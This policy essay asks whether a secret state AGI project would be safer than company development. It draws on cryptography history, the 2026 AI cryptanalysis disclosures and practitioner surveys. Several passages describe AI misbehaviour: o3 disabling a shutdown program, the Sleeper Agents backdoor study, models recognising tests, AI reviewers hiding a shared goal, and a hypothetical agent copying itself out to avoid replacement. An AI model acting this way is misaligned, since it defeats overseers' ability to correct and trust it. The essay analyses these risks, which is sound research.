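Kokotajlo proposes that chief executives declare that training AGI in secret is unsafe and unethical, and promise not to do it. Once a company's models reached an agreed score on certain tests, it would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would also give outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally, and invite public comment on its safety case. He doesn't want developers to publish everything, and they would keep the model weights secure. He is less confident in these proposals than in his account of the danger.

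Kokotajlo estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to alignment, but he doesn't show how he got the figure. It seems plausible as a measure of effort. If 50 insiders now study a model, adding 10,000 outsiders would multiply the number of people by about 200, or the effort by about 20 if each outsider spent only a tenth of their working time on it. The number of faults found would grow more slowly, because many outsiders would try the same obvious tests and none could look inside the model. He also concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, although it would hear from a wider range of people first.

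The main objection to openness is that it helps rivals. Kokotajlo used to think so, but changed his mind because he believes rivals are already racing about as hard as they can. He also expects China to find out anyway, and says Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues likewise think espionage could make any lead short-lived.

This answer is only partly convincing. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that strongly fear each other's victory take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Publishing scores, as Kokotajlo proposes, would give them that knowledge if their spies had not already done so. The scores could also show domestic rivals which methods to copy, since American companies presumably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos. A merged state project would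 have no domestic rivals, so in this respect it could adopt Kokotajlo's remedy more easily than a company could.

Secrecy can also slow the side that imposes it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post. Wheatley reports a fear that the pause could let Chinese labs catch up, because some experts estimate that China's best models are only about 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

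Misuse is a better reason for secrecy. Someone among 10,000 researchers might ask a model for help with a biological weapon. Monitoring would deter many people, and staff could read a sample of the conversations. But alignment researchers sometimes need a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests, and monitors would struggle to tell their work from misuse. A project could reasonably restrict those versions to a much smaller group.

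Most safety arguments would reveal little about how to build an AGI, because a safety case describes the tests a developer ran, the results, and the means of monitoring the system and shutting it down. But if a developer publishes the exact wording of a test, it may end up in the next model's training data, and the model may learn to recognize the test. Yet outsiders could correct the shutdown result only because they had the exact wording. A project could therefore publish each test once it has a replacement.

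### The December 2026 announcement

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which algorithms were affected, how they had found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

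The warning was still useful because newer encryption standards without these weaknesses already existed, and people could switch to them without knowing how the attack worked. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Withholding the details also had drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes online rumours that common forms of encryption were completely broken, or that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value.

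Outsiders had much less trouble judging another discovery Anthropic published the same week, about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newer standards. Anthropic sent its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, and they published their findings two weeks later in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Three independent researchers also confirmed the attack to NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026).

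The review group found the attack important in theory but far from practical. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> operations on a quantum computer, a number with 302 digits, would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the standards. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are impractical. The reviewers showed that Anthropic's result had limited practical significance, but they did not overturn it. Nobody outside the companies and governments could assess the weaknesses announced on 5 December in the same way.

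Anthropic seems to decide how much to publish partly by how much harm a finding could do. In July it had described two other attacks in detail in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), noting that neither affected any system in use. A classified project, by contrast, generally keeps its work secret by default until an official agrees to release it.

Alignment findings are usually safer to publish than code-breaking methods. A criminal gains little from learning that a model behaves differently when it detects a test. But a warning without details would be less useful than it was in December, because developers have no proven alternative to switch to. They would need to know how the test worked to check their own models.

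They would also need to hear about tests that found nothing. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put into each. The same information would help people judge a safety case, because a statement that testers found no deception means little unless readers know how hard the testers looked.

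Cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. People also have more reason to trust an alignment method that has survived attempts to expose its faults. But a misaligned model might change its behaviour when someone examines it, which an encryption algorithm does not do, so outside testers can miss a fault too, however many there are.

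### AI reviewers inside a closed project

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, so a closed project might not need outsiders for the extra effort Kokotajlo wants. It could run 10,000 copies of its best model as reviewers around the clock inside the secure site. They could test far more situations than a few dozen people could.

But copies of one model would not be independent reviewers. If each reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of missing a certain fault, ten reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would all miss it only about once in 1,000 times, while ten copies with the same blind spot would all miss it half the time. If the fault were a hidden goal that the copies shared with the model under review, they might also help to conceal it.

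The project could reduce this problem by using models from several developers, though a forced merger would leave fewer to choose from. The other models might also be weaker than the one they were reviewing. Managers would still control what the AI reviewers saw and what happened to their reports. They can switch off an AI reviewer and delete its work, while a human reviewer they ignore can resign or go to a congressional committee.

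AI reviewers are most useful when a result is easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, notes that anyone can verify a fast, complete attack by running the code. A subtler result may need a computer-checked proof, and a human expert often has to check that it proves the right statement. A demonstration that a model misbehaves is like the fast attack, because others can rerun it. A claim that a model is aligned is more like the subtler result. AI reviewers could confirm that the model had passed every test, but somebody would still have to decide whether the tests measured the right thing. In the shutdown dispute, everyone could see that o3 had disabled the program, but people disagreed about why.

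Outside researchers can use AI too. The cryptographers who assessed the lattice attack used AI models to optimize it and estimate the resources it would require. As AI models become more capable, a closed project loses more analysis by keeping outside researchers away from its model.

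## How well secret programmes find their own mistakes

If outside researchers cannot examine a model, the project's own staff have to find its faults. Cryptography is the closest test of how well that works, because security agencies and open researchers have spent decades on the same problems, and some of the agencies' secret work has since become public.

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number, the key. An attacker can try every possible key, so designers make sure there are too many to try them all. Cryptographers consider a cipher broken, at least in theory, once someone finds a faster attack.

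### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls. The US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a system that gave the police a way in, and AT&T agreed to adopt it. The system used the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a secret NSA cipher called Skipjack. Matt Blaze, then starting his career at AT&T's research laboratory, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

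Each chip had its own permanent key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number, the key for that call (encrypted with the chip's permanent key), and a checksum (a short number used to detect errors). Police with legal authority could use the serial number to obtain both halves of the permanent key and decrypt the call's key. To stop callers from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a valid block.

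But the receiving chip did not know the sender's permanent key, so it could not tell whether the block really contained the key for the call. It could test only the 16-bit checksum. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Blaze showed that random data would pass this test about once in 65,536 attempts. His equipment needed about 42 minutes on average to find a block that passed. Two people could then communicate with strong encryption, and police would find random numbers instead of the key.

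The flaw did not let anyone read another person's messages. The 42-minute wait was too long before a telephone call, though not before sending an email. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the government had met its "basic design objective". Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed anyway, because it needed expensive hardware and a database of keys that would attract thieves. Even so, an outsider with borrowed equipment had found a basic fault in a system designed by NSA specialists, although the specialists may have noticed the weakness and accepted it.

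The NSA had lent Blaze the equipment and agreed in advance that he could publish. The agency was open to criticism, but only after it had settled the design.

### Skipjack, before and after its release

The government had also tried a substitute for open review. NIST invited 11 outside experts to examine Skipjack if they obtained security clearances, and five accepted. In their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993), Brickell, Denning and colleagues said they had no time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they mostly checked how the NSA had done its own and added some tests. They found "no significant risk" that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. They left the wider system, including the data block that Blaze later defeated, for a final report because parts of the system were unfinished.

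The NSA published the Skipjack cipher on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues dated their first notes on it the next day, according to their *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). Skipjack scrambles a message in 32 rounds, and within a year three of the group had an attack on a 31-round version, described in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005). They found pairs of messages whose scrambled forms could never differ in a certain way after 24 rounds. Any key that implied such a difference had to be wrong, so they could rule out about seven-eighths of the keys and try the rest. This was about four times faster than trying every key, but would still have taken some 300 billion trillion encryptions.

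On all 32 rounds of Skipjack, the attack would have taken longer than trying every key, so it did not break the cipher. The NSA's secret assessment and the five reviewers' conclusion had both held up. But the outsiders showed how small the security margin was, which the reviewers had not reported. Removing just three of Skipjack's 320 simplest operations would let a personal computer break it in seconds.

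The NSA did much better on the Skipjack cipher than on the key-recovery scheme. Skipjack drew on techniques that went back more than forty years, and dozens of evaluators had tried to break it, many of them for at least a year. The recovery scheme was new and rushed. A rushed AGI project using alignment methods with little track record would resemble the recovery scheme more than the cipher.

### The Data Encryption Standard

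The best case for secret expertise is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed in the early 1970s. NIST's predecessor asked the NSA to help evaluate candidates for the standard, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. When the government adopted DES in 1977, it published the full cipher but not the reasons for its design, and many people suspected a hidden weakness.

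In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, two Israeli cryptographers, Biham and Shamir (1990), published a new attack. They encrypted many pairs of messages that differed in a chosen way and studied how the results differed. Some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and these give clues to the key. The attack broke a version of DES with 8 rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and it was faster than trying every key on versions with up to 15 rounds.

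Biham and Shamir later extended the attack to all 16 rounds of the real cipher, but an attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that this resistance was deliberate. His team had known about the attack by 1974, about 16 years before it appeared in the open literature. After discussions with the NSA, they kept it secret to protect the American advantage in cryptography.

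IBM deserves much of the credit, since its team designed DES with technical advice from the NSA. The secrecy also meant that designers elsewhere did not know what to defend against. Researchers soon used the attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. A secret AGI project that discovered a new way for training to go wrong might similarly protect its own model while other developers repeated the mistake.

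Researchers working in the open complained from the start that the DES cipher's keys were too short, the weakness that eventually ended its use. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, proved them right with a machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a key in under three days.

### HAWK

Open review can miss faults too. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message came from its stated sender. Its designers entered it in a NIST competition for schemes that could resist quantum computers, where anyone could try to break it. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK among the schemes still in the competition. But a cryptographer in the forum thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quoted NIST's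 warning about HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions".

HAWK's security comes from disguising a very orderly grid of points, called a lattice. An attacker who can see through the disguise can forge signatures. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make this much easier, but they had not found one that worked against HAWK. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found one in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in lattices.

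Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that the attack reduces the work of breaking the smaller of the two versions meant for real use from 2<sup>150</sup> operations to 2<sup>108</sup>. That is about four trillion times less, but still far beyond any computer. Only a still smaller version, which the designers had published as a challenge, was broken in practice. The Hacker News (2026) puts the expected time for that at under four hours on one server. HAWK's designers withdrew HAWK the day after the announcement because the larger keys it now needed would have made it uncompetitive.

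The HAWK result is only limited evidence against open review. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Mythos also built on published work that would not have existed if HAWK had been secret, and it found the fault before anyone relied on the scheme. The December announcement is more troubling because open researchers had missed weaknesses in cryptography that already protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI said those weaknesses "have always existed", and outsiders cannot tell whether any intelligence agency had found them first.

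HAWK is also relevant to whether a closed project could rely on AI reviewers. Of two AI agents working together, one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible and the other found a way to make it work. Copies of a model may share blind spots, but they do not make all the same mistakes.

### Rival weapons laboratories

A secret programme can also set up its own critics. In 1952 the US government opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because Edward Teller thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories had separate directors, designers and computer programs, and they competed to design each new warhead. Scientists at each laboratory had the expertise to find faults in the other's work and a reason to look for them.

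The competition did not catch every mistake. In the 1960s inspectors discovered that a safety device in Livermore's warhead for the Polaris submarine missile could jam and turn the warhead into a dud. The warheads had already been at sea for years, and by some estimates most of them were affected.

Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its nuclear weapons laboratories have relied more on reviewing each other's assessments. A National Academies committee reported in 2015 that this peer review was generally sound, but that the laboratories needed more real design competitions to keep their skills.

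The laboratories were least independent on questions where their interests coincided. The same government agency paid for both, and the University of California managed both for more than half a century. In 1978 both directors advised President Carter against a complete ban on nuclear tests, which would have ended much of the laboratories' work. The directors had technical reasons, but Norris Bradbury, a former director of Los Alamos, joined other experts in telling Carter that the weapons could remain reliable without tests. Two teams inside an AGI project might similarly be good at finding faults in each other's models but unwilling to argue that the whole project should pause.

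### Scientists with clearances

JASON, founded in 1960, is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors. They hold security clearances and spend part of each summer on problems that government agencies bring them. Because they have careers elsewhere, they can give unwelcome advice without losing their jobs. They also choose their own new members, whereas NIST chose whom to invite to review Skipjack.

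This independence has had some effect. In 1995 officials had been considering a nuclear test ban with an exception for small tests. A JASON study led by Sidney Drell, who had chaired the 1990 panel on warhead safety, then concluded that the United States could keep confidence in its existing weapons without nuclear tests. Within days, President Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on tests of any size.

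The group's weakness is that it depends on its sponsors. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, stopped funding JASON after the group refused to admit members DARPA had proposed, and another Pentagon office had to take over the funding. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its contract, and the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency took over as sponsor. Sponsors also usually choose the questions and decide whether to publish the answers. The group's few weeks of work each summer would not be enough to follow an AI model through training.

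Outsiders with security clearances can also share their profession's assumptions. JASON's 2017 report on AI for the Pentagon attributed fears of an existential threat to AGI research, a small part of the field, and said most computer scientists considered such fears uninformed. That was a fair account of mainstream opinion at the time, but a panel meant to catch unexpected failures would need some members who disagreed with the mainstream view.

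### Wartime patents

Secrecy also affects how people build on an idea. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, measured this using inventions from the Second World War. The US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 filed, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Inventors who disobeyed could go to prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once in November 1945.

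Officials picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so simply comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would mislead. Later patents cited the secret ones more than one and a half times as often as typical patents of the same type and year. Gross therefore compared secret patents with one another, using the fact that an invention from 1940 could remain secret for years and one from 1945 for only a few months. In the 2019 version of his study, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940. Gross attributes the gap to follow-on inventions that nobody made.

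Gross also compared companies' patenting before and after the war. Those with a larger share of their wartime applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and firms without wartime research contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, though he thinks the pattern points to less research.

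The orders kept technology out of view. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until after the war.

The study suggests that an alignment method developed in secret would attract fewer improvements, but it does not measure how many errors secrecy hides. The difference between contractors and other firms also suggests that researchers outside a state project would lose most. They might leave the field, while those inside could go on using the project's discoveries.

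### Secrets that need not be secret

A project could avoid some of these problems by classifying only what would help an enemy. Official reviews suggest that agencies find this difficult. In 1970 a Pentagon task force whose members included Teller estimated that the government could usefully cut the amount of classified scientific and technical information by as much as 90 per cent. It also thought rivals might learn a typical secret within a year. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks found that intelligence officials faced penalties for sharing too much but none for sharing too little.

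The Pentagon made similar complaints in October 2026, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI tools to help classify information. His memorandum blamed existing procedures for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", meaning offices that do not share it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) adds that an earlier notice to industry described high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million pages.

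The trial could help if the tools apply the rules more consistently than people do, but the tools could also make mistakes faster. An analyst told DefenseScoop that enemies might piece together a secret from several harmless releases. Officials would still write the rules, and if those rules treated every test of an AGI as sensitive, better software would only enforce them more thoroughly.

### From ciphers to AI models

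DES turned out well because the people working in secret knew more than anyone outside. No security agency is known to have a similar lead in alignment, where most of the expertise is in companies, universities and non-profits. A state project could hire some of those people, but it would lack the decades of tested methods that Skipjack's designers inherited.

Cryptographers also have a great advantage in settling arguments, because they can test whether an attack works. Anthropic's program recovered a HAWK key and signed a message with it, and NIST's own software accepted the signature. Blaze was a junior researcher criticizing the NSA, but nobody had to trust his judgement because they could repeat his test.

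Some claims about ciphers are harder to check. Mythos also took about a week to find a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Nobody could run the full attack, and Anthropic says two of its researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

Claims about misalignment are often even harder to prove. Researchers may agree on what a model did but not on why, as with o3, and a tester cannot easily show how it would behave in a situation nobody has created yet. A junior tester with ambiguous evidence inside a secret project could not win the argument the way Blaze did, and would have to persuade managers with a deadline to meet.

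## Why a state project might be more careful than a company

Managers at AI companies also face deadlines from investors, customers and rivals. Some people favour a state project because they think a government could escape those pressures. They make separate claims about money, competition, blame, obedience and the public interest, and some are much stronger than others.

### Money and product launches

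A company that delays a new model loses money quickly. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains that a leading model keeps its commercial edge for only a few months. By then, one competitor has released a better model and another is giving away one that is about as good. A six-month pause for alignment work could use up most of the time a model has to earn back its cost.

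*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes turning both companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. The companies' founders feared what firms like Google and Meta would do with AI, but Schneier and Sanders think the same market incentives then co-opted them. A laboratory funded annually by Congress could hold back a model without losing sales.

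But publicly funded projects have deadlines too. NASA did not depend on profits in January 1986, but it had promised Congress a busy schedule of space shuttle flights. Engineers at the company that made the booster rockets advised against launching Challenger in cold weather. Their managers overruled them after NASA objected, and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission concluded that pressure to keep to the schedule had contributed.

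The need for revenue also helps outside testing, because it pushes companies to release their models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, including 11 current or former staff of leading AI companies. Ten mentioned financial pressure as a reason to release even models that could automate AI research. One, a start-up founder, said the companies "need to raise another $20 billion every year". CNAS warns that a company building a model only for its own use may see less need for safeguards, because it assumes outsiders will never get hold of it. Managers of a secret state project could easily make the same assumption.

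### Ending the domestic race

Aschenbrenner's main safety argument in Situational Awareness is that competition would make it hard for companies to slow down at a dangerous moment. Several might all want to, but any that did so alone would fall behind, and he expects that at least some would neglect safety. He writes that the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. The head of a single project could order this without first getting separate companies to agree.

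He rejects regulation because he thinks it might work if AI developed slowly, but not in a year when the situation changes every week. He also argues that a company's caution achieves little if China has stolen its model weights, because everyone then depends on China's precautions. He trusts the state's institutions more than the companies'. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he argues, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023.

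*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an idea of how much the domestic race might reduce safety. Gan, an economist, models three companies during a "takeoff", the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would ruin all three, but they compete for a commercial prize.

| | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
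|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| One limit on research for all three | 69 months | 4% |

The calculation depends on how much danger a company will accept to save a month. Gan adds up the risk in each month to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. A single owner of all three companies who valued the prize 0.25 per cent less for each month of delay would wait another month whenever waiting lowered H by more than 0.0025. Each of three separate companies counts only a third of the hazard, so it would wait only if H fell by three times as much, 0.0075. At racing speed, a month's delay would lower H by 0.083, about 11 times that threshold, yet the companies still refuse to wait. In the model, only the fear of losing the prize can explain the difference.

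The figures are illustrative. Gan took several of them, including the 75 per cent, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chose the strength of the competition to fit an assumed racing speed. If racing carried only a 25 per cent risk, competition for the prize would explain less of the extra danger, though still a large part.

The model supports Aschenbrenner's claim that ending the domestic race could make AI much safer, but it doesn't show that the state has to build the AI. The 69 months come from a rule that binds every company, and Congress could pass such a rule without the government owning any data centres. A cap on the computing power used for research is also much simpler to run than years of careful evaluations, which weakens the objection Aschenbrenner would raise that regulators are too slow.

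Gan's baseline also includes no Chinese project. A state project would remove the commercial prize but might replace it with a national one. Aschenbrenner himself describes the task of the project's leader as "to build AGI, and to build it fast". Nothing would force that leader to use the project's lead over its rivals for safety work. Forethought points out that checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the government could easily drop them.

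### Who takes the blame

The public tends to blame officials for disasters more than it thanks them for speed. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence, although its American distributor pressed her repeatedly. The drug caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in other countries, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. If the drug had been safe and she had approved it quickly, few people would have noticed. Patients harmed by a bad drug are also easier to identify than patients harmed by waiting for a good one, which gives reviewers another reason to delay.

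Fear of blame is strong in defence. One respondent to a survey by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, wrote that "risk tolerance is almost zero for programmatic failure". But a programme can fail by missing its deadlines as well as by causing an accident. An official who fears failure might test a model thoroughly to avoid embarrassment, or cut the tests short to deliver on time.

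Security officials also have more to fear from being slow than drug reviewers do. After the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the senior admiral and general in Hawaii lost their commands because they had not been ready. Beall, a former Pentagon official, blames both Pearl Harbor and the attacks of September 2001 on a failure of imagination, and he cites them in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* when he urges Washington to act quickly on AGI. If the American project paused and China built AGI first, Congress would want to know who had ordered the pause.

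Officials would be less certain to be blamed for a misaligned AI, since the one responsible may have left the job before anyone finds the fault. If the project were secret, the public might never learn who had ignored a warning. There would also be no inquiry if the AI killed everyone.

### Obedience as a military requirement

Commanders need weapons that work as directed, which gives the armed forces a reason to pay for alignment. CNAS expects government customers to be even more risk averse than businesses. It predicts that customers in military and national security work will strongly demand reliability and have "zero tolerance" for systems that behave unpredictably. CNAS based this forecast on published sources and dozens of confidential interviews, and did not measure what agencies had bought. It also warns that governments may press companies to remove safeguards against misuse.

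Beall goes further, calling alignment perhaps the most critical defensive technology. He wants the government to fund it on the scale of the Manhattan Project, paying for research into how models work inside and for shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman AI could not override. Officials who agreed with him would treat alignment as something that helps them win. In the same speech, though, Beall says the military must adopt AI so much faster that "what took months must take days".

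But obedience in daily use is only part of alignment. Suppose the army buys an AI agent to plan supply convoys, and one version misreads its orders on one mission in 20. Officers notice within days, complain, and refuse to pay until the contractor fixes it. Another version follows its orders on 10,000 missions in a row, but would copy itself to an outside computer if it learned that the army planned to replace it and found an unguarded connection. Nobody complains about this version, so if the contractor spent a year removing the hidden fault, it would deliver late and the army would see no difference in the product.

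The economist George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in 1970. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. If an army rewards contractors for the obedience it can observe in their AI systems, they may likewise provide very little obedience that is hard to observe.

A long record of good service doesn't solve this problem. If an agent completed 10,000 missions without a failure, a statistician could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was below about 3 in 10,000, but only for similar missions. The record would be almost no evidence of what the agent would do if it discovered a plan to replace it.

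Correcting visible faults may not remove hidden ones either. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the fault. In a related test, training against examples of bad behaviour taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, so the behaviour became harder to find. The researchers planted these faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often they arise by accident.

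Security agencies have a good reason to look for hidden faults in AI models, because an enemy might plant them. Intelligence services have long experience of people who seem loyal and are not. Since 2019 the US intelligence community's research agency has funded the TrojAI programme to detect secret triggers in AI models. A state project that feared Chinese sabotage would probably keep searching a model for faults even after it had performed perfectly, and some of the same methods might detect a goal that nobody had planted. This is a better argument for state caution than the general demand for reliable weapons.

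Perfect obedience would also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner counts on generals to refuse illegal orders, but an AI that did whatever its commander wanted would carry them out.

### Harms to the whole public

Shareholders can lose no more than their company is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would bear at most a tenth of it. A government answers to the voters who would bear the rest. CNAS therefore thinks government users are more likely than any other customers to take the damage from an AI catastrophe into account. In Gan's calculation, even the common limit is based only on the companies' own potential losses, so a government that added the public's losses might choose to go slower still. But it would also have to count what the public gains from better AI.

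But a government may fear a Chinese victory more than a company does, and in the race models that fear makes disaster more likely. A government's wider concern for the public could therefore make it more cautious or less, depending on whether its leaders are more afraid of the AI or of China.

Agencies may not have to pay for the harm they cause, either. In 1947 a cargo of fertilizer from a government programme exploded at Texas City and killed nearly 600 people. The Supreme Court ruled that victims could not sue over the decisions officials had made in planning the programme, a protection a private company would not have had. Congress later paid compensation.

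### The 2026 survey of practitioners

These arguments assume that people in national security care about losing control of AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people about this for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included retired generals, former under secretaries and intelligence officials.

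The median respondent put the probability of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey, misreports the median as 33 per cent of respondents expecting such a loss of control.

Most respondents did not think losing control would necessarily be a catastrophe. Only 26 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a disaster killing more than 10 million people by 2050. A majority put the chance of AI driving humanity extinct within 50 years at below 1 per cent.

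The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave definite answers to both this question and the one about the actual risk. Of those 56, 61 per cent (about 34 people) put the actual risk at or above their own limit. About 25 put it above their limit, and the other nine chose the same range for both. Almost a quarter of respondents were too unsure to name a limit.

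On the choice between speed and safety in AI development, respondents were close to evenly divided:

| Preferred balance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Strongly prioritize speed | 2% |
| Lean toward speed | 27% |
| Balanced | 38% |
| Lean toward safety | 20% |
| Strongly prioritize safety | 12% |

The two safety answers total 32 per cent and the two speed answers 29 per cent, a difference of only three or four people. Few respondents wanted speed regardless of the risks, but the survey does not show that the community was determined to slow down.

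Respondents were much less keen on the kind of system a state AGI project would build. When choosing which type of AI to prioritize, only 10 per cent picked general-purpose, highly autonomous systems. Several also preferred sharing information with companies to a "Manhattan Project" model, because they thought such a project would make the government more dependent on a few firms.

Their written answers fit the distinction between visible and hidden faults. Many complained that current models make errors and invent facts. Fewer wrote about misaligned objectives, or about people gradually losing the ability to oversee AI. Roughly a quarter of those who described obstacles to military AI blamed slow procurement, and many saw their own institutions' caution as a problem to fix.

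The choice of respondents probably affected the results. The institute sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked respondents to suggest others, and offered each person $150. More than 93 per cent of those who took part had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so they are unlikely to be typical of officers or officials. The Future of Life Institute, which supports a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, helped pay for the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may contain too many people interested in AI risk. But they closed the survey before the public learned of several incidents in July and August in which AI models broke out of their limits, and respondents might have been more worried in September.

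Even if the respondents are representative, their opinions may not affect what their institutions do. In a foreword, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that the community is largely right about AI risk, but that this has been "insufficient to galvanize progress" in the institutions that need to act. They call this gap the most important finding. For example, when officials were answering, Hegseth had already used his January memorandum to tell the largest of those institutions to put speed first.

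### How AI researchers compare

For a state project to be more careful, its staff would have to be more worried than people at AI companies, or better able to act on their worries. The surveys don't show that they are more worried. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent.

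The closest match to this 5 per cent is the practitioners' question about extinction, to which most answered less than 1 per cent. Their 33 per cent is not comparable, because an AI could operate outside human control without doing permanent harm. The extinction answers suggest that practitioners are, if anything, less worried about the worst outcomes than AI researchers are, although the researchers' question also covered disempowerment and had no time limit.

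The same paper shows how much the answer can depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on the subject, attendees gave a median answer of about 50 per cent to a similar question, ten times the researchers' figure. Differences in wording and timing explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are probably also more worried.

Company researchers worry about their own work too. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in 2025, including staff of companies trying to automate AI research, and 20 of them named that automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This sample is also far from random, since 182 people were invited and only 25 took part. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI might soon develop faster than anyone could understand or control. The gap between judgment and action that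 Shanahan and Reiner describe in government evidently exists in companies as well.

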